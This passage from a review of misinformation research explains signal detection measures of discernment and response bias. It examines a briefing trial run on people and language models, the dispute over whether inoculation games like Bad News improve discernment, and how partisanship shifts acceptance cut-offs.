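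If people become stricter, the points slide down the curve towards the bottom left. If they use mostly 1s and 7s, the points bunch together. Neither change moves the curve. Across the three arrangements, AUC varied by only 0.019, while the difference score varied by 1.183.

AUC is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, counting a tie as half. Suppose a person rates three true claims 6, 5 and 3, and three false claims 4, 3 and 2. This gives nine pairs of one true and one false claim. The true claims rated 6 and 5 are each rated higher than all three false claims, for 6 points. The true claim rated 3 is lower than the 4, tied with the 3 and higher than the 2, for 1.5 points. The AUC is therefore 7.5/9, or 0.83. If they had rated the true claims 7, 6 and 3 instead, their difference score would rise but their AUC would stay the same.

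When the distributions are normal with equal spread, d′ and AUC can each be calculated from the other. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and the imaginary reader's d′ corresponds to an AUC of about 0.88 both before and after the warning. But researchers usually draw straight lines between the points and add up the area beneath them, which leaves out the area between the lines and the curve. For the seven points above, this gives 0.74 instead of 0.76.

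With yes/no answers there is only one point between the two corners, and the area under the straight lines is

(1 + *H* − *F*)/2

AUC calculated this way from yes/no answers is the difference score on another scale. It would fall from 0.80 to 0.725 for the imaginary reader, so it does nothing to remove response bias.

### A trial in which the choice of index mattered

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested whether people judge claims better once they know the persuasion strategies that recur in misinformation. To find those strategies, the researchers analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. They sorted what they found into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority and appeals to fear. In July 2026, they randomly assigned US adults to one of five conditions:

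- no briefing
- a reminder that using a persuasion strategy doesn't make a claim false
- an accuracy prompt
- a strategy briefing, which described the 13 groups and how they combine, followed by three practice claims
- the full briefing, which added the reminder to the strategy briefing

The final sample was 749 people. Each rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how believable 7 true and 13 false claims were. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote all the false claims, and the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources. They had preregistered the difference score as the main outcome and AUC as a secondary one.

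They ran the same five conditions on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It answered as 50 simulated US adults, with profiles built from real people's survey answers. Each simulated adult rated 240 false and 40 true claims about events after the model's training data ended.

| Briefing | Difference score, people | AUC, people | Difference score, model | AUC, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
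| None | 2.05 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Reminder only | 1.96 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy prompt | 2.17 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Strategies only | 2.15 | 0.79 | 1.61 | 0.82 |
| Full | 2.28 | 0.80 | 2.06 | 0.81 |

Among people, the full briefing raised the difference score by 0.23 points compared with no briefing (95 percent confidence interval −0.12 to 0.58), but this was not significant after correction for the three main tests (p = 0.39). The comparison with the reminder alone was not significant either. However, AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.80 (p = 0.047).

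The AUC result is fragile. Guo and colleagues didn't correct it for multiple tests, and it depends on excluding three people who entered through a leaked survey link with made-up identification codes. Excluding them was justified, but the p-value was 0.20 when they were included. Participants were also more likely to drop out of the two conditions that taught strategies (15 percent, compared with 8 percent in the others), so those who remained may have been more motivated. Guo and colleagues calculated that dropout alone could not reverse the direction of the estimates.

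The full briefing seemed to help mainly with unfamiliar claims. For claims on topics that participants said they had known little about, it raised the difference score by 0.42 points, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.80. For familiar claims, the gain was 0.04. In a planned test, Guo and colleagues found clear evidence that the effects of the briefings depended on familiarity (p = 0.0004). But participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, which could have influenced those ratings. The briefing didn't make people distrust true claims. The average rating of true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in every condition, while the average for false claims fell from 3.03 without a briefing to 2.80 with the full one.

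The data don't support the conclusion that the full briefing helped people rank claims correctly without pushing their ratings further apart. Both indices moved in the same direction, and the interval for the difference score includes gains of more than a quarter of the control group's score. One p-value above 0.05 and another below it don't establish that the two effects differ. AUC may have given the clearer result because it removes some of the noise caused by differences in how widely people spread their ratings. For example, a cautious participant who rates everything between 3 and 5 gets a small difference score however well she ranks the claims. The clearer result may also have been due to chance. We can't conclude that the briefing improved average discernment, but we can't rule out a modest gain. The benefit for unfamiliar claims deserves a new trial that measures familiarity beforehand.

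The difference score and AUC diverge much more clearly in the language model. Adding the reminder to the strategy briefing raised the difference score from 1.61 to 2.06, with a narrow confidence interval around the gain, but didn't raise AUC at all. The reminder alone raised the difference score from 0.77 to 1.00 and left AUC almost unchanged. It mainly moved this model's ratings further apart without improving their order. Someone who looked only at difference scores would credit the reminder with better discernment.

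That conclusion doesn't hold for every model. Guo and colleagues repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using false claims for which the model reported no factual basis. The strategy briefing alone lowered AUC from 0.68 to 0.60, but adding the reminder raised it to 0.81, a large improvement in ranking. The tiny p-values in both model experiments need careful interpretation because they reflect variation among simulated people within one model, not possible variation across claims or models.

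*Beyond Belief* (2026) reports shifts in the cut-off in several other language models. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, three kinds of message used to test protection against misinformation raised the cut-off, c, by 0.28 to 0.33 and changed AUC by less than 0.005. One of the three was an unrelated message, so the model became more suspicious even without a relevant lesson. By contrast, a bare warning raised AUC by 0.061 in Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT.

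### Why d′ and AUC are not enough

The formula for d′ gives the right answer only if the two distributions are normal and equally spread. True claims might vary more in believability, for example because some are familiar facts and others are startling news. Suppose false claims have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and true claims have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A person with a cut-off at 0 accepts 84 percent of true claims and 50 percent of false ones, so the formula gives a d′ of 1.0. If a warning moves her cut-off to 1.5, she accepts 50 percent of true claims and 7 percent of false ones, and d′ rises to 1.5. Only her caution has changed, but she appears much more discerning. A version of the theory allows for unequal spreads, but estimating the extra quantity takes more than one pair of hit and false-alarm rates.

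Researchers who calculate d′ from rating scales must also choose the lowest rating that counts as "true". *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* counted ratings of six to ten as acceptance, which treats a hesitant six the same as a confident ten. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart*, a study of verified and unverified conspiracy claims, used AUC instead because it uses the whole scale and makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

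Small numbers of claims cause trouble for both indices, but especially for d′. If a participant accepts every true claim, z(1) is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the rate. A common correction replaces 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*) and 0 with 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of claims of that kind. The highest possible d′ then depends on the length of the test:

| True claims | False claims | d′ for a perfect performance |
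|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.82 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.07 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.15 |

Puebla and colleagues gave each participant 8 true and 8 false headlines in each of two conditions. At that length, misjudging one true headline and one false one lowers d′ from 3.07, the value for a perfect score, to 2.30. The first row of the table matches the news test in Baraković, Pezo and Baraković Husić (2026), *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, which had four true items and two false ones. The study compared answers item by item. If it had used d′ with this correction, someone who answered every item correctly would have scored only slightly higher than the imaginary reader, who gets a fifth of claims wrong.

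Very easy claims can make d′ and c impossible to separate. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell imagined items from perceived ones. In one experiment, the hit rate stayed near its maximum, with z(*H*) at about 2.75. Only the false-alarm rate could vary, so c always equalled d′/2 − 2.75, and any increase in caution also raised d′. The same would happen in a news test if everyone accepted all the true headlines.

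AUC ignores the distance between ratings, which sometimes matters. Someone who rates every true claim 4 and every false claim 3 has an AUC of 1, as does someone who rates every true claim 7 and every false claim 1, but their difference scores are 1 and 6. If the second person is more certain, she may be more likely to act on her beliefs, and AUC wouldn't reflect that. Her difference score would, but it would also be higher if she just preferred extreme numbers. Researchers can't distinguish certainty from that preference using the ratings alone.

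### When the cut-off is the problem

A person with good sensitivity can still make many mistakes if their cut-off is badly placed. The credulous person in the first example accepted half of all false claims before the lesson and about a fifth afterwards. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, his share of correct answers rose from 72.5 to 79.5 percent. A researcher who looked only at d′ would conclude that the lesson had no effect.

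Researchers view the cut-off differently. Higham and colleagues call it a "nuisance variable", which makes sense for the choice between a 6 and a 7, since that may reflect only habit. But Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, treat a low cut-off as a separate reason people accept false information. They argue that an intervention should never reduce sensitivity, but that it need not aim to raise it. A little more caution may be the right remedy for people who can tell true claims from false ones but are too quick to say "true".

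The best cut-off depends on the mix of claims and the cost of each kind of error, and *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the general formula. For judgements of news it becomes

best c = ln(β)/d′

β = (share of claims that are false/share that are true) × (cost of accepting a false claim/cost of rejecting a true one)

If the two kinds of error are equally bad and there are as many true claims as false ones, β is 1 and the best c is 0. In the feed of 95 true claims and 5 false ones, with the errors still equally bad, the best c for a reader with a d′ of 1.68 is about −1.75. That reader would accept nearly all the true claims and about 82 percent of the false ones. A c of 0 is neutral in that it puts the cut-off midway between the two distributions, but that isn't necessarily the most sensible place for it.

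### Matching the index to the question

| Question | Suitable index |
|---|---|
| Do people accept fewer false claims? | False-claim belief |
| How much more often do people accept true claims than false ones, with the cut-off they actually use? | Difference score from yes/no answers |
| How far apart are people's ratings of true and false claims? | Difference score from ratings |
| How well can people tell true claims from false ones, wherever they place the cut-off? | AUC for ratings; d′ for yes/no answers |
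| Do people lean towards "true" or "false"? | c |
| Do people accept claims that suit their views more readily (myside bias)? | Difference in c between unwelcome and welcome claims |

A researcher testing whether a lesson taught people to tell true claims from false ones should therefore prefer AUC, and collect the ratings needed to estimate it well. Finding out whether a warning led people to make fewer mistakes requires the acceptance rates themselves, along with the mix of true and false claims people see in daily life. Researchers should also choose the main index before the experiment, since calculating all of them gives several chances to find a significant result.

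Gawronski and colleagues recommend finding out why people accept false claims before designing an intervention. Suppose one group accepts 95 percent of true claims and 50 percent of false ones, while another accepts 60 percent and 40 percent. The first group has a d′ of 1.64 and leans heavily towards "true", so a warning could help. The second has a d′ of 0.51 and doesn't lean either way. If a warning made the second group more cautious, the group would reject more false claims, but its rejections of true claims would rise by about as much.

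## Do inoculation games improve discernment or only raise suspicion?

Researchers who choose different indices can reach opposite conclusions from the same answers. This happened with Bad News, a free browser game meant to protect players against misinformation. People have played it more than a million times. The psychologists who first tested it concluded that it helps players spot false posts, but others who reanalysed the same data concluded that it mostly makes players suspicious of posts in general.

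The game Bad News is based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. The theory holds that exposure to weakened arguments helps people resist stronger ones later, just as a vaccine containing a weakened virus helps the body resist infection. The player acts as a fake news creator who tries to gain followers without losing credibility, and earns a badge for each of six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarising groups, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The game takes about 15 minutes. Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation, works in much the same way but teaches only three techniques.

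### The early evaluations

Roozenbeek and van der Linden published the first large evaluation in 2019. About 14,000 players volunteered for an in-game survey and rated the same five posts before and after playing, from 1 ("not at all reliable") to 7 ("very reliable"). The researchers had made up three of the posts, and the other two were true. Ratings of each false post fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the true posts changed by no more than 0.04.

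The earlier study had no control group, so Basol and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 198 people to play Bad News or Tetris. Participants rated 18 false posts and 3 true ones before and after playing. Ratings of the false posts fell further among the Bad News players, which the team called "clear evidence in support of the intervention". They didn't report the ratings of the true posts. Maertens and colleagues (2021) followed players for up to 13 weeks and also left the true posts out of their main analysis. The main analyses in both papers therefore measured only belief in false claims.

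### What the critics found in the same data

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the raw data from five papers, one on Go Viral! and four on Bad News. They calculated each participant's AUC before and after the game, along with an index of response bias from −1 (a lean towards "true") to 1 (a lean towards "false"). The table gives some of their results, and its last row comes from a further experiment that Higham and colleagues analysed in the same way.

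| Data | Participants | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 survey, Bad News | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Basol and colleagues, Bad News | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Basol and colleagues, Tetris | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Maertens and colleagues, first experiment, Bad News | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| Maertens and colleagues, first experiment, Tetris | 60 | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
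| 2022 survey, Bad News | 1,216 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Only the 2019 survey shows a clear improvement in AUC, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute it to the true posts. One was about President Trump wanting to build a wall on the Mexican border, and the other was about Britain leaving the European Union. Players rated these 6.1 out of 7 on average before the game, and 15 minutes of play probably could not make anyone doubt them. These two posts therefore would not have revealed whether the game made players more suspicious of less familiar news. Basol and colleagues used more obscure true posts, such as one about low television ratings for the Super Bowl. Participants gave those the top rating only about 10 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the two posts in the 2019 survey.

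The 2022 survey is the clearest example of how the choice of index can change the conclusion. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden had 1,216 players rate seven false posts and two true ones. Ratings of both kinds fell after the game, but those of the false posts fell further, so the difference score rose and the game appeared to have improved discernment. When Higham and colleagues reanalysed the ratings, AUC had barely changed (p = 0.45), while the bias index had risen by 0.37 standard deviations. By their calculation, the data were about 25 times as likely if AUC had stayed the same as if it had changed. The difference score had risen because players had shifted their cut-off, as it did for the credulous person in the previous section.

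Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also pooled their results. AUC rose by 0.17 standard deviations in the eight groups that played an inoculation game and by 0.09 in the five control groups. The difference of 0.08 was not significant (p = 0.61). Game players leaned further towards "false" than the control groups did, with a difference in response bias of 0.41 standard deviations (p = 0.012).

The pooled result supports the claim about suspicion better than the claim in the paper's title. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations for the games' effect on AUC, which is consistent with either no benefit or a useful one.

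Graham and colleagues (2023) ran four replications in Canada with more true posts than earlier studies had used. According to the summary in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, discrimination among 353 undergraduates did not improve detectably (p = 0.70), but participants were more inclined to judge posts false (p < 0.001). These results match the critics' view.

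### Evidence that inoculation helps

Simchon and colleagues analysed a much larger collection of 33 inoculation experiments, with 37,025 participants, and reached the opposite conclusion. They used a hierarchical Bayesian version of signal detection theory, which estimates effects for each experiment and for the whole collection together. They found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a commentary on the dispute, Stafford calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis.

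The finding that inoculation games raise d′ without changing c is surprising because it implies that players also accept more true posts. Suppose a player accepts 74 percent of true posts both before and after a game, but the share of false posts she accepts falls from 26 to 22 percent. Her d′ rises by 0.13, but her c also rises by 0.06 because she now answers "false" more often. Any improvement that comes only from rejecting more false posts raises c by half as much as it raises d′. If the finding is right, inoculation increases trust in reliable news, the opposite of what critics fear.

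Critics can't infer general suspicion from a rise in bias alone. In the 2019 survey, the bias index rose because players rejected more false posts, while they accepted about as many true ones as before. The case for general suspicion is stronger in data like the 2022 survey's, where bias rose but AUC did not.

Some individual studies also favour the games. Iyengar and colleagues (2023) tested 1,002 adults from Indian universities using Indian headlines. The Southampton critics reanalysed the data and found that AUC had risen by 0.45 standard deviations, far more than in the earlier studies. But participants rated different sets of headlines before and after the game, and the second set may have been easier.

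Seabrooke and colleagues tested this explanation with 150 people of Indian nationality. They used the same headlines, but about half the participants saw the two sets in the original order and the rest saw them in reverse order. Average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and neither this change nor the change in response bias was significant. There was weak evidence that participants who saw the sets in the original order became somewhat more suspicious.

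This result casts doubt on the Indian finding but doesn't explain it. If easier headlines had produced the original gain, participants who saw the sets in the original order should have improved too, and they didn't. Differences between the two groups of participants, or chance, could be responsible. The new study was also designed to detect effects of at least 0.30 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a gain of 0.1.

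Axelsson and colleagues (2024) tested 516 school students aged 16 to 19 in Sweden. Their average AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after they played Bad News. Seabrooke and colleagues call the effect negligible because its reported size is 0.06 standard deviations. That figure seems too low for such a rise, since a slightly smaller one in the 2019 survey, from 0.88 to 0.91, amounted to 0.17 standard deviations. The Swedish effect was probably small rather than negligible, but the study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of it was due to the game.

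Leder and colleagues (2024) found that Bad News works better when players also do exercises that tell them whether they judged posts correctly. In one experiment, all 2,558 participants played the game, but only some did the exercises. According to figures from Seabrooke and colleagues, AUC rose by 0.06 standard deviations with feedback and fell by a non-significant 0.05 without it. Response bias rose by 0.16 with feedback and by 0.35 without it. The benefit for discrimination was tiny, but feedback seems to have prevented about half of the extra suspicion.

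Bad News teaches players what manipulation looks like but little about how to recognise reliable news, so players who learn only the warning signs may start to see them everywhere. Players who get feedback also learn when they have wrongly rejected a true post.

### A third synthesis

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* compares inoculation with several other interventions, using individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. It is a network meta-analysis, so it can compare two interventions that no experiment tested against each other, as long as both were tested against something in common, such as a control group. The main results below come from 19,260 of the participants. A positive change in c means a stronger lean towards "false", and the brackets give 95 percent credible intervals, which have a 95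 percent probability of containing the true effect according to the model.

| Intervention | Participants who received it | Change in discrimination | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.21) |
| Media literacy | 5,015 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| Accuracy prompts | 1,150 | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) |
| Payment for correct answers | 1,246 | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |

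Inoculation made people more suspicious without making them more discerning, much as the critics had found. Payment was the only intervention that clearly improved discrimination, and it did so without increasing suspicion. (It may have changed how carefully or sincerely people answered, rather than what they were able to judge.)

The result for inoculation is weaker than the total of 30,530 suggests, because only 729 people in the main analysis had received it. The network meta-analysis also lost about 28 percent of participants because of how the ratings were prepared. To calculate d′, the researchers converted every rating into "true" or "false". On scales with an odd number of points, the middle rating is neither, so they treated it as missing and excluded participants with missing answers.

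This is a particular problem for inoculation, since the standard test of Bad News uses a seven-point scale. Players who chose a 4 for any post may be more cautious or less certain than those who never did, and the game may not affect both groups equally. The researchers checked their results using only scales with an even number of points, but this left no inoculation data, so the check can't show whether the exclusions changed the inoculation result.

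The paper also reports that discrimination improved three to four weeks after the interventions. In its supplementary results, however, the improvement at four weeks is an estimate for the control groups. The inoculated groups' performance relative to the controls was 0.22 lower at that point than immediately after the intervention. The delayed improvement is therefore not evidence that inoculation takes time to work.

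### Why the syntheses disagree

The two syntheses may disagree partly because they differ in precision. The critics pooled eight groups of players and could easily have missed a small improvement in discrimination that Simchon and colleagues found across 33 experiments. The two sets of results on discrimination are therefore compatible. They conflict more seriously over suspicion, where the critics found a clear rise and Simchon and colleagues found none.

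The choice of experiments could explain some of the difference in results. According to Stafford, inoculation's proponents conducted all 33 experiments. If so, the 33 exclude the replications by Graham and colleagues and by Seabrooke and colleagues, neither of which found better discrimination. Van der Linden also co-wrote both the first evaluation of Bad News and the synthesis of the 33 experiments. But the critics used the proponents' data too, so authorship alone can't explain why the results differ.

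The inclusion of videos cannot explain the difference either, because Simchon and colleagues report better discrimination for games as well. But videos raise a separate measurement problem. In one YouTube experiment, viewers of an inoculation video became better at naming the manipulation technique used in a statement. Higham and colleagues object that the researchers showed no statements without manipulation, so viewers might have seen manipulation in those statements too. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, likewise tested whether an Instagram video helped people identify manipulation techniques. Identifying techniques is a reasonable aim for a lesson about them, but it is a different skill from telling true claims from false ones.

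Spotting manipulation and judging veracity can conflict. Players rated how manipulative each post was for Go Viral!, but how reliable it was for Bad News. A true story can use emotional or polarising language, and Seabrooke and colleagues cite research that found highly polarised coverage in reputable newspapers. A player who marks such a story down has applied the lesson correctly, but her veracity score falls. False posts don't always look manipulative either. One made-up post in the Bad News tests claimed that a pay dispute would delay the eighth season of *Game of Thrones*, which sounds no less plausible than the true post about Super Bowl ratings. Syntheses that combine the two kinds of rating may show improvement in one skill and miss a lack of improvement in the other.

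The most promising explanation for the conflict over suspicion is that the experiments used posts that differed in how easy they were to judge. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020) tested Bad News with two sets of posts, each with six false and two true. After the game, the bias index rose from 0.21 to 0.36 in the harder set, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in the easier one. AUC did not improve significantly in either. If the larger synthesis contains many experiments with easy true posts, it would show less suspicion than the critics found, even if the games had the same effect on news that is hard to judge. Checking this would require comparing the syntheses experiment by experiment and accounting for the difficulty of the posts.

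The 2022 survey had 1,216 players but only two true posts, so it is a poor guide to how players would respond to true news in general. This weakens the critics' favourite example as well as the proponents' results.

Tests before and after a game also need a control group, because people's answers may change for reasons unrelated to the game. In a trial of Go Viral!, AUC was higher a week after the game than before it, but it also rose among people who had played Tetris instead. The later test used different posts, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude were easier.

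Older meta-analyses don't resolve the dispute. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* that inoculation improves discernment, but only 12 of the 42 studies they gathered reported how well people told credible claims from false ones. They also included many interventions other than games, and Seabrooke and colleagues point out that the effects on real news were mostly negative in the studies that the critics also analysed. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pools 40 studies with 85,373 participants, but its two outcomes are belief in misleading content and willingness to share it, so it doesn't measure discernment.

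### How much could the games still help?

Both sides accept that people rate false posts as less reliable after playing Bad News. There is good evidence that, in some tests, players do this without getting any better at telling true posts from false ones. It is still unclear whether the games improve discernment slightly on average, and whether they make players more suspicious of true news outside an experiment.

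A reader with a d′ of 1.3, which corresponds to the AUC of 0.82 in the 2022 survey, and a neutral cut-off would accept 74 percent of true claims and 26 percent of false ones. At the most favourable end of the network meta-analysis's interval, inoculation would change these figures to about 76 and 24 percent. If it only made her more suspicious, by the average amount, she would accept both kinds of claim about 3 percentage points less often. In a feed of 95 true claims and 5 false ones, she would then reject 3.3 more true claims and 0.16 more false ones, so the added suspicion would be worthwhile only if believing a false claim were about 20 times as harmful as rejecting a true one.

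These figures are rough because they rest on so few inoculated participants, but they suggest that even a modest rise in suspicion could outweigh a small gain in discrimination. Any rise may also be temporary. In a second experiment by Maertens and colleagues, players leaned further towards "false" immediately after the game, but the shift was no longer detectable nine weeks later.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to Bad News or to a similar game that shows the same posts without teaching them to spot manipulation, as Seabrooke and colleagues propose. It would use many true and false posts of similar difficulty, counterbalanced between the two tests. An analysis by researchers outside the dispute would also help. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, describe a preregistered meta-analysis that separates sensitivity from response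 bias. The 13 experiments they had included by June 2025 tested warning labels, media literacy lessons and other interventions, but no inoculation games.

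## Partisan bias and the sincerity of reported beliefs

Some readers accept most news that suits their political side and doubt most news that doesn't. If a researcher calculates a single response bias across all headlines, these two tendencies can cancel out. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng (2025), in *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary people. In the version below, each person judges 80 headlines, 20 of each kind. "Congenial" headlines are those that suit the reader's side.

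| Headlines | Even-handed reader accepts | Partisan reader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial and true | 14 | 18 |
| Congenial and false | 6 | 10 |
| Uncongenial and true | 14 | 10 |
| Uncongenial and false | 6 | 2 |

Both readers accept 28 of the 40 true headlines and 12 of the 40 false ones, so each has a difference score of 0.4 and makes 24 mistakes. The even-handed reader's mistakes favour the two sides equally. But 20 of the partisan reader's mistakes favour her own side, because she believes 10 false headlines that suit it and rejects 10 true ones that don't.

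Myside bias is readier acceptance of claims that suit one's own views than of claims that don't, whether true or false. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, measure it as a difference between two cut-offs:

myside bias = c for uncongenial claims − c for congenial claims

The partisan reader's c is −0.64 for congenial headlines and 0.64 for uncongenial ones, so her myside bias is 1.28. The even-handed reader's myside bias is 0. Over all 80 headlines, c is 0 for both readers.

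Pooling the headlines also lowers the partisan reader's d′, from 1.28 on each side's headlines to 1.05 on all 80, because she uses a different cut-off for each side. The even-handed reader's d′ is 1.05 either way. A researcher who pooled the answers would miss the partisan reader's bias and underestimate how well she tells true from false within each side's news.

### Poor reasoning or partisanship?

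Pennycook and Rand attribute belief in false news mainly to poor reasoning, meaning that people go with their first impression instead of stopping to think. They argue that if partisanship distorted people's judgement, people would be worse at telling true news from false when the news suited their side. If anything, the evidence suggests they are better at it. *Hungarian, lazy, and biased*, a study of a representative sample in Hungary, found that participants distinguished real from fake headlines slightly better when the headlines matched their politics.

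Gawronski, Nahon and Ng reply that this test is the wrong way to look for partisan bias. The partisan reader would pass it because she accepts true headlines 40 percentage points more often than false ones, whichever side the headlines favour. *Truth sensitivity and partisan bias in responses to misinformation* (Gawronski, Ng and Luke, 2023) instead defines partisan bias as a lower cut-off for accepting congenial information.

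Studies that measure both discernment and the cut-off find that partisanship mainly affects the cut-off. Pfänder and Altay found 31 samples, from 14 papers, in which participants had rated news from both political sides. Whether the news suited participants' politics had no significant effect on discernment (a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.01 to 0.17). But the scepticism bias was 0.78 standard deviations higher for news that clashed with their politics. These figures imply that people rated both true and false news roughly 0.4 standard deviations lower when it clashed with their politics. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found a similar pattern for politicians' statements, with an effect of about 0.66 on overall belief and about 0.08 on discernment.

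Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people from 31 US experiments to test reasoning and partisanship in a single model. Participants were clearly more inclined to answer "true" when a headline suited their politics (an estimate of 0.29, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.22 to 0.37). The effect of this political match on discrimination was unclear (0.10, from −0.01 to 0.20). People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were much better at discrimination (0.66, from 0.52 to 0.81) and slightly more inclined to answer "false". More education was not clearly associated with better discrimination.

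Reasoning skill helps explain how well people tell true news from false, while partisanship helps explain which false stories they believe and which true ones they reject. Pennycook and Rand were wrong to treat equal discernment as evidence against partisan bias, but that mistake doesn't undermine their finding that people who reason more carefully are better at judging news.

However, careful reasoning may not reduce myside bias. Sultan and colleagues found that the effect of political fit on the cut-off was somewhat stronger among people with better reasoning scores (0.16, from 0.09 to 0.24). One explanation is that skilled reasoners are better at finding reasons to believe what suits them. Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is small and some large studies of similar ideas did not find it.

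Hubeny and colleagues looked for personality traits that might predict myside bias. In one study, 274 US Democrats and Republicans judged political headlines, and in another, 222 people from Britain and the United States judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Reasoning scores correlated with d′ at about 0.3 in both studies, but their correlations with myside bias (0.11 and −0.12) were not significant. Actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, did not reliably go with less myside bias either, although some psychologists define it as a way of avoiding that bias. None of the 15 traits predicted myside bias consistently. The samples were small enough to miss weak relationships, but a strong protective effect of careful thinking is unlikely.

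Studies also disagree about which party is more biased. Sultan and colleagues found that Republicans were less discerning than Democrats, but the two parties did not clearly differ in how much their judgments depended on whether the news suited their politics. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, showed 1,393 US participants 80 items drawn at random from Google News and three fact-checking sites. Conservatives were less discerning than liberals but also less swayed by whether the news suited their politics. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* found conservatives both less discerning and more biased. The studies agree about discernment but not about bias, so it would be unwise to call one party more biased based on any single set of headlines.

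The timing of a study may also matter. Nieman Lab reported on research that used news quizzes to test whether people could tell a true story from a fake one. People were 4 percent more likely to choose the true story if it favoured their party, and 11 percent more likely in the days before the 2020 US presidential election.

### Rejecting unwelcome truths

Gawronski, Nahon and Ng also argue that partisans err more by rejecting uncongenial truths than by believing congenial falsehoods. Pfänder and Altay's results fit this argument. They found a scepticism bias of 0.58 for uncongenial news and −0.20 for congenial news, though the second figure was not clearly different from zero.

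Hubeny and colleagues' averages show the size of the problem. In the political study, d′ was 0.52, the overall c was 0.38 and myside bias was 0.66. If we place the two cut-offs equally far on either side of the overall c, they are at 0.05 for congenial headlines and 0.71 for uncongenial ones. The same calculation for the vaccine study, where the averages were 1.21, 0.15 and 0.90, gives cut-offs of −0.30 and 0.60. These imply the following acceptance rates:

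| Claims | Politics | COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial and true | 58% | 82% |
| Congenial and false | 38% | 38% |
| Uncongenial and true | 33% | 50% |
| Uncongenial and false | 17% | 11% |

A typical participant in the political study was therefore slightly more likely to believe a false headline that suited their side (38 percent) than a true one that didn't (33 percent, with the other 67 percent rejected). In the vaccine study, participants believed 38 percent of the false headlines that suited their views and rejected 50 percent of the true ones that didn't, so the two error rates were closer.

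The difference between the errors comes from the overall lean towards "false", not from myside bias. If c were 0 over all claims, the two cut-offs would lie equally far from the midpoint, and people would reject uncongenial truths as often as they believed congenial falsehoods. Sultan and colleagues found no overall lean. Their participants judged 68.5 percent of true headlines and 67.2 percent of false ones correctly, and individual experiments leaned in either direction. People clearly do often reject uncongenial truths, but whether this is the main partisan error depends on how believable the headlines are.

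A difference in cut-offs doesn't show that people are protecting their side, either. Someone who has read for years that a politician is corrupt has a reason to find a new corruption story plausible, even if her sources were wrong. Psychologists call this the Bayesian account because it attributes myside bias to strong prior beliefs. Hubeny and colleagues chose some of their 15 traits to test this account and others to test the idea that people defend cherished beliefs because it feels good, but their results supported neither.

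Familiarity could also explain some or all of the apparent effect of partisanship, because people probably see more news that suits their side. In the six studies where participants said whether they had seen a headline before, Sultan and colleagues found a strong tendency to call familiar headlines true (1.03, from 0.67 to 1.34).

### Answers that cheer for a side

All these results assume that people tell researchers what they believe. In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, the American National Election Study asked how unemployment had changed since 1980. The rate had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 percent. More than 80 percent of strong Republicans said it had improved, compared with about 30 percent of strong Democrats.

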